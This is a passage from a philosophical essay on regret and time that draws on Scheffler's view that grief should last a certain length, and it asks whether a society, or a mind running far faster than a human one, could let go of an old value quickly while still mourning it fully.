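Regret is also hard to explain in terms of errors and harms. In his 2025 book *One Life to Lead*, Scheffler argues that it matters when good and bad things happen in a life. Marginal Revolution's *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler's stance on time neutrality* (2025) gives one of his examples, that people who lose someone they love want to grieve for a certain length of time. A widower might refuse a harmless pill that would end his grief in an afternoon, because he thinks his wife deserves to be grieved for longer.

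People who give up a value they have lived by for fifty years might feel something similar. This is perhaps the best reason to think that letting go should take time even when nothing can go wrong. But a widower grieves after the death, and he does not mourn for less time because it was sudden. People in the fast country could likewise adopt the new norm in five years and mourn the old one for the rest of their lives. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human one could mourn for what felt like a year in under nine hours. Its human friends might think it heartless, even though by its own sense of time it had grieved for as long as they would have.
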